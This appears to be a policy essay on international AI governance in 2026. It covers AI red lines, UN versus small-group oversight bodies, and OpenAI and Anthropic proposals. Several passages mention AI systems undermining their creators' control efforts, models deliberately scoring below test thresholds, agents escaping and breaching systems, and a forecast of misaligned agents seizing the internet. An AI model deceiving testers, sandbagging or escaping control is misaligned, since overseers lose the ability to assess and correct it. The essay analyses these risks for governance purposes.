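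The self-improvement line is harder still. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces more capable AI) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

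The Beijing line permits this work if people explicitly approve it and assist. Google DeepMind could fairly reply that its staff do both. But the signatories did not specify whether people must approve each change to the code, each experiment or the project as a whole. If approving the project is enough, a manager could approve it in January, agents could work on it until June, and the new model would count as approved even if nobody understood how the agents built it. The other 12% of code changes prove little either way, because many of them may be trivial. The line concerns what an AI is able to do, so a company could cross it without ever letting its AI work alone. Testing for that ability would mean letting the AI try, under tight containment.

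Supporters of the red lines can answer that the Venice thresholds were meant to supply the missing precision. A country can forbid dangerous driving in general terms and also set a blood alcohol limit, so that police can act before anyone crashes. Likewise, a regulator could set a threshold for a model's success rate in simulated attacks and act when a model reaches it, without waiting for serious losses. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework that pairs red lines with early-warning indicators in areas such as hacking, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and autonomous AI research. An accompanying report describes tests of 18 large models against them, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

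This is a good answer for cyberattacks and weapons. The Venice statement contains no numbers, but experts can debate numbers and revise them. The answer is weaker for deception, because a model that can mislead its testers can also score below the threshold on purpose. Governments also can't use any measure of capability to determine how much human direction counts as approval. They would have to decide that themselves, probably by listing the stages of AI research at which a named person must sign off.

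### Shanghai, the Global Call and London

The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. Its signatories wrote that some existing AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They came close to reporting that systems had reached the red line on deception, which the scientists had set sixteen months earlier. No part of the Beijing plan was in place to respond. The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.

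Two months later, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. The call urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

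The Global Call does not endorse any particular red lines, but its organisers offer examples. Some would restrict uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Including these restrictions broadens the campaign's appeal but probably makes a treaty harder to reach, because armies want some of what the restrictions would forbid.

The organisers also reworded two of the Beijing lines. Their cyber example drops the condition of serious loss and forbids the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. This is clearer about what an agent must be able to do, though lawyers could still argue over whether a health insurance portal is critical infrastructure and whether OpenAI had "released" its agent. Their self-improvement example is looser than the Beijing line. It covers only significant improvements and requires human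 authorisation but no longer human assistance, so a company could comply by having one person sign off.

To meet its deadline, the campaign suggested that the UN's Scientific Panel could publish a brief on red lines and the Global Dialogue in Geneva could summarise them in an outcome document. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution could invite negotiations, or a group of willing states could open talks on a treaty. But the Panel wrote its two briefs on the Hugging Face incident and capacity-building, and red lines were not among the four points of emerging agreement in Geneva.

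In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not reached an agreement. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still asking for agreed red lines in September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). This was the closest governments had come to the alliance of willing states that the campaign had hoped for. Xinhua reported that Guterres requested a framework in November, but even if states kept to his schedule, it would arrive almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

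IDAIS had by then turned to more immediate dangers. Its fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt with attacks by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors using AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states had been capable of. They thought some damage was already likely, and expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

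The London statement asks governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into "a legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises (Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University, 2026). Defenders would get early access to new models so they could fix security holes before attackers found them. For biology, the signatories want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen every order, and developers of open models to remove the most dangerous material from their training data. The statement does not mention red lines or propose a new international body.

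These requests are easier for rival governments to accept. The United States and China, which the signatories singled out as having a particular responsibility, both have reason to fear a terrorist with a powerful hacking tool. Each can also strengthen its own hospitals and power grid without knowing what the other is doing. Delayed release would be harder to agree on, because it would put the greatest burden on developers that publish their weights, many of which are Chinese.

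The London priorities only partly fit the incidents of the following months. The signatories had treated loss of control as one of the "risks ahead", and most of their measures were meant to stop malicious people from using AI. The agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches belonged to OpenAI itself, so identity checks on customers would not have stopped them.

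## Whether the UN or a smaller group of states should run such a body

None of the three sets of proposals rejected the UN. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2023 of "an international authority" but did not mention the UN. Ho and colleagues left open whether governments should build new organisations or adapt existing ones. The IDAIS scientists called for multilateral institutions in their Beijing and Venice statements, but did not specify whether these should be part of the UN.

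A proposal bypasses the UN if it gives the work to a group that most UN members cannot join, not if it merely leaves open who should run the body. Some of the 2026 proposals come close to bypassing it. A middle option is an autonomous AI agency that reports to the UN, as the IAEA does. The practical questions are who writes the rules and who acts when a state breaks them.

### The case for the UN

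UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported an agency modelled on the IAEA soon after OpenAI suggested one, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He pointed out in June 2023 that only member states could create it. The final report of his High-level Advisory Body on AI, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), did not recommend creating such an agency yet. It instead proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and a small office in the UN Secretariat. It added that states might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

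The first half of that condition looks much closer to being met after the incidents of 2026. The second half is doubtful because, although a few companies still build the frontier models, open models follow within about a year.

The Advisory Body's best argument for the UN was that other AI initiatives leave out many countries. It looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. Those 118 countries may one day host data centres, and their hospitals run on software that an AI agent could attack, but they have little reason to enforce rules that others wrote for them. Wide membership also closes a loophole, since a developer could otherwise avoid a safety case requirement in ten states by training its model in an eleventh.

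The UN also has legal ways to create such a body. The General Assembly can set one up by vote, as it did with the Scientific Panel, but it can't make a state admit inspectors. A treaty can require the states that ratify it to admit them. Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention at a UN-linked conference in Geneva, and nearly every country now belongs to the inspectorate it set up in The Hague.

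The Security Council can bind every state at once. In 2004 its resolution 1540 obliged all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and to control exports of related materials. A similar resolution could require every government to register its large data centres. It would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so the United States and China would each have to vote for it or abstain.

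### The case for a smaller group

Supporters of a smaller group can argue that the UN is too slow. The Global Digital Compact called for a scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel published its first report in July 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, feared that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The UN's governments next meet on AI governance in May 2027 and review the Compact that autumn. Amodei's forecast may well prove too alarming, but even if it is a year too early, the UN would have to move much faster than it has so far.

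The necessary expertise is also outside the UN. National institutes such as Britain's already employ people who test frontier models, which the UN's Scientific Panel cannot do. Only a few governments have to agree for rules to affect frontier AI: those of the United States and China, where most of the developers are, and those of the places that control the supply of advanced chips. One of these places is Taiwan, which is not a UN member. An AI body outside the UN could include both Taiwan and China through an arrangement like the one in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, where Taiwan is a member under the name "Chinese Taipei".

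The 1963 test-ban treaty is probably the best precedent. A committee of eighteen nations had discussed a ban in Geneva without success. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then settled the text in Moscow in under two weeks. They invited all other states to sign, and more than a hundred did.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty gives only limited support for starting with a small group. France and China took no part in the Moscow talks, refused to sign and later tested bombs in the atmosphere. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Each could detect other kinds of test from or near its own territory, without anyone's permission. A small group can therefore agree quickly when its members can check on each other from a distance. A limit on AI training would be more like a ban on underground tests,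 because inspectors would have to enter data centres.

### Many bodies instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment forecast that both the UN and smaller groups of states would have a role in a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no single authority above them. Climate policy works like this, with a UN treaty, a scientific panel, several funds and smaller groups such as the G20. The UN could handle issues on which every country needs a say, leaving narrow coalitions to act where only a few states are able or willing to.

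This forecast has held up so far. By December 2026 there were two UN bodies, a network of national safety institutes and a channel between the US and Chinese governments. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband plans to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The G20 is a compromise, since it is smaller than the UN but includes the United States, China, India and the African Union. However, it works by consensus, so any member can block a standard.

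The Carnegie Endowment also warned that overlapping bodies leave gaps, and that states unhappy with one forum can move to another or create a rival. Overlap is tolerable for research or for sharing benefits, because having two scientific panels does little harm. It is worse for inspection, because a developer that can choose between two inspectorates will probably choose the more lenient one.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals in 2026

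OpenAI changed its position several times in 2026. In May it favoured a body that would include China, in June it circulated a memo on slowing development, and in July Altman proposed a forum led by the United States. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, dated 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. He also wanted countries to decide in compatible ways when AI development should slow or stop. He thought the United States needed credible standards at home before it could lead abroad, which OpenAI also argued in *Keeping America out in front on AI*.

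Twelve days later OpenAI published its plan for those international standards, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which includes the heading "The United States should lead". According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and build on safety institutes in ten other countries, including Britain, India and Kenya but not China. The standards would cover how to measure how much research AI does on its own inside a company, which automated research should trigger an immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents.

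OpenAI specified that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to adopt them. This is much weaker than the inspection agency it proposed in 2023, although its warnings have become stronger. The charitable explanation is that OpenAI now expects national governments to do the enforcing and wants international standards that Washington might accept. This strategy is reasonable but does little about a country that declines to adopt the standards.

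On 23 September, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common safety standards. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for slower progress. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would again. Foreign governments cannot check such a promise, which is a good reason to want an outside inspector.

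OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

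OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model gives to each next piece of text)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A lower score is better. The score depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into pieces, so companies could not compare scores without a common test. Somebody would have to keep the test secret and run it on unreleased models. But Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. They also did not say where the first limit should be. The proposal needs something like the 2023 agency, but OpenAI did not include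 it.

Anthropic is more open about preferring a smaller group, at least to begin with. In February 2025 it put the need for democratic societies to lead in AI ahead of its other concerns. Its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was mainly for the US federal government. Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In the second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise forbid such agreements. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

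Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that the evaluators had started work and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Embedded evaluators could be the start of an inspectorate, because an international body could later send its own staff to work alongside them.

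The last step is harder to carry out as Amodei describes it. He wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which deny China the most advanced chips. He reasons that a lead gives American companies room to slow down. But China's government could just as easily conclude that the rules exist to preserve that lead, and would be hard to persuade otherwise while the controls last.

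### Washington and Beijing

The US government objects to global authority over AI, wherever that authority is based. The day after Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". A coalition outside the UN would therefore face much the same objection if it had real powers, though OpenAI's voluntary standards might avoid it.

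China has supported UN work on AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backed discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and China voted for the Panel's members in February 2026. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against forming a "clique" in technology and forcing others to take sides. But this support has required little of China, because neither UN body can inspect a Chinese developer. China also looked beyond the UN in July 2025, when its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the government wanted to base in Shanghai.

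The United States and China have also been talking directly. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described tentative contacts about a hotline just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

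The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks.

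These results are modest, and neither government has agreed to let the other check anything. Still, a channel for reporting incidents could be valuable, and the UN has nothing comparable. If an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, the Chinese government needs to hear quickly that it was an accident.

### Development or catastrophe

Many poorer countries suspect that an agency designed to prevent catastrophe would neglect what they need from AI. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2024 that AI's benefits had received less attention than its dangers in international governance. It suggested that this may be because the leading initiatives under-represented policymakers from the Global South, where discussion has centred more on development. The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023, for example, would have dealt only with existential risk.

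The reply is that poor countries would suffer badly in a catastrophe because they have fewer people to repair a hospital network after a cyberattack and less money for vaccines if somebody uses AI to design a pathogen. Some of their governments have voiced this concern. At the Security Council, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned against letting "the cost of today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

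Inspections and technical help for poorer members compete more for money than for attention. The IAEA pays for inspections largely from its members' compulsory dues, but its technical help depends mostly on voluntary contributions, which developing countries have complained for decades are unpredictable. An AI agency funded the same way would soon face the same complaint. Funding both from compulsory dues would be fairer, but it would also give the richest states another reason not to join.

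Separate bodies would let the inspectors concentrate on a few dangerous projects, as OpenAI wanted. But the inspectors would then have little to offer states without frontier developers.

### Access in return for compliance

States that accepted the rules could also get cheaper AI, computing power or models adapted to their languages in return, perhaps through Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar exchange.

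Critics object that access spreads dangerous capabilities. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but there were no international inspections, so the example is stronger evidence against unchecked access than against access itself. Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear technology makes weapons programmes more likely. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start them. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, partly because they attract more scrutiny and have more to lose from sanctions.

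With AI, the danger depends on the form of access. A country that receives a model's weights can remove the safeguards and keep the model permanently. If the country instead uses the model over the internet, it receives only answers, and the developer can watch for misuse and cut off access in seconds, whereas Canada could not take back the plutonium. The objection is therefore strong against sharing weights and fairly weak against hosted access with limits on hacking and biology. Hosted access has a political drawback, however, because a government that runs its schools or clinics on a foreign model would depend on whoever can switch it off.

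A worse problem is that the bargain rewards the wrong states. The United States and China build their own frontier models and do not need anyone to give them access. Most of the states that do need it have little AI development to restrain. In the nuclear case, countries such as Sweden and South Korea gave up weapons they might have built. The closest equivalents in AI are countries with money, electricity and many chips. Their promises to register data centres would become more valuable as training gets cheaper, but they can also afford to buy access.

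Rival suppliers weaken the offer further. Fu Cong urged countries to promote open-source models, and Kratsios told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits. A country that can download a Chinese model less than a year behind the frontier, or buy an American one, has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for access. The bargain could work only if the main suppliers imposed the same conditions, so the United States and China would have to agree first. Until they do, access is more useful for bringing smaller states into a UN body than for making anyone comply.

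### What would favour each home

The first real test of the US-China channel will be an embarrassing incident. If an American or Chinese company's AI agents escape and its government tells the other within days, a small group can probably handle the most urgent work. If the other government learns of it from the press three months later, the case for an independent body becomes much stronger. Allowing evaluators from one country to work inside a company in the other would be even better evidence that a small group can do the job, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree even on a few inspections when they negotiated the 1963 nuclear test ban.

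The case for the UN would be stronger if the ability to train dangerous models spread. A deal among five or six governments can cover frontier AI while a handful of companies build it, but not once developers in thirty countries can train such models. The negotiations in New York in May 2027 will show whether the United States is willing to work through the UN at all. Agreement on general principles would prove little, but if the UN decided that autumn, with American and Chinese votes, to give the Panel its own budget and a right to test unreleased models, that would be good evidence that the UN could run an inspectorate.
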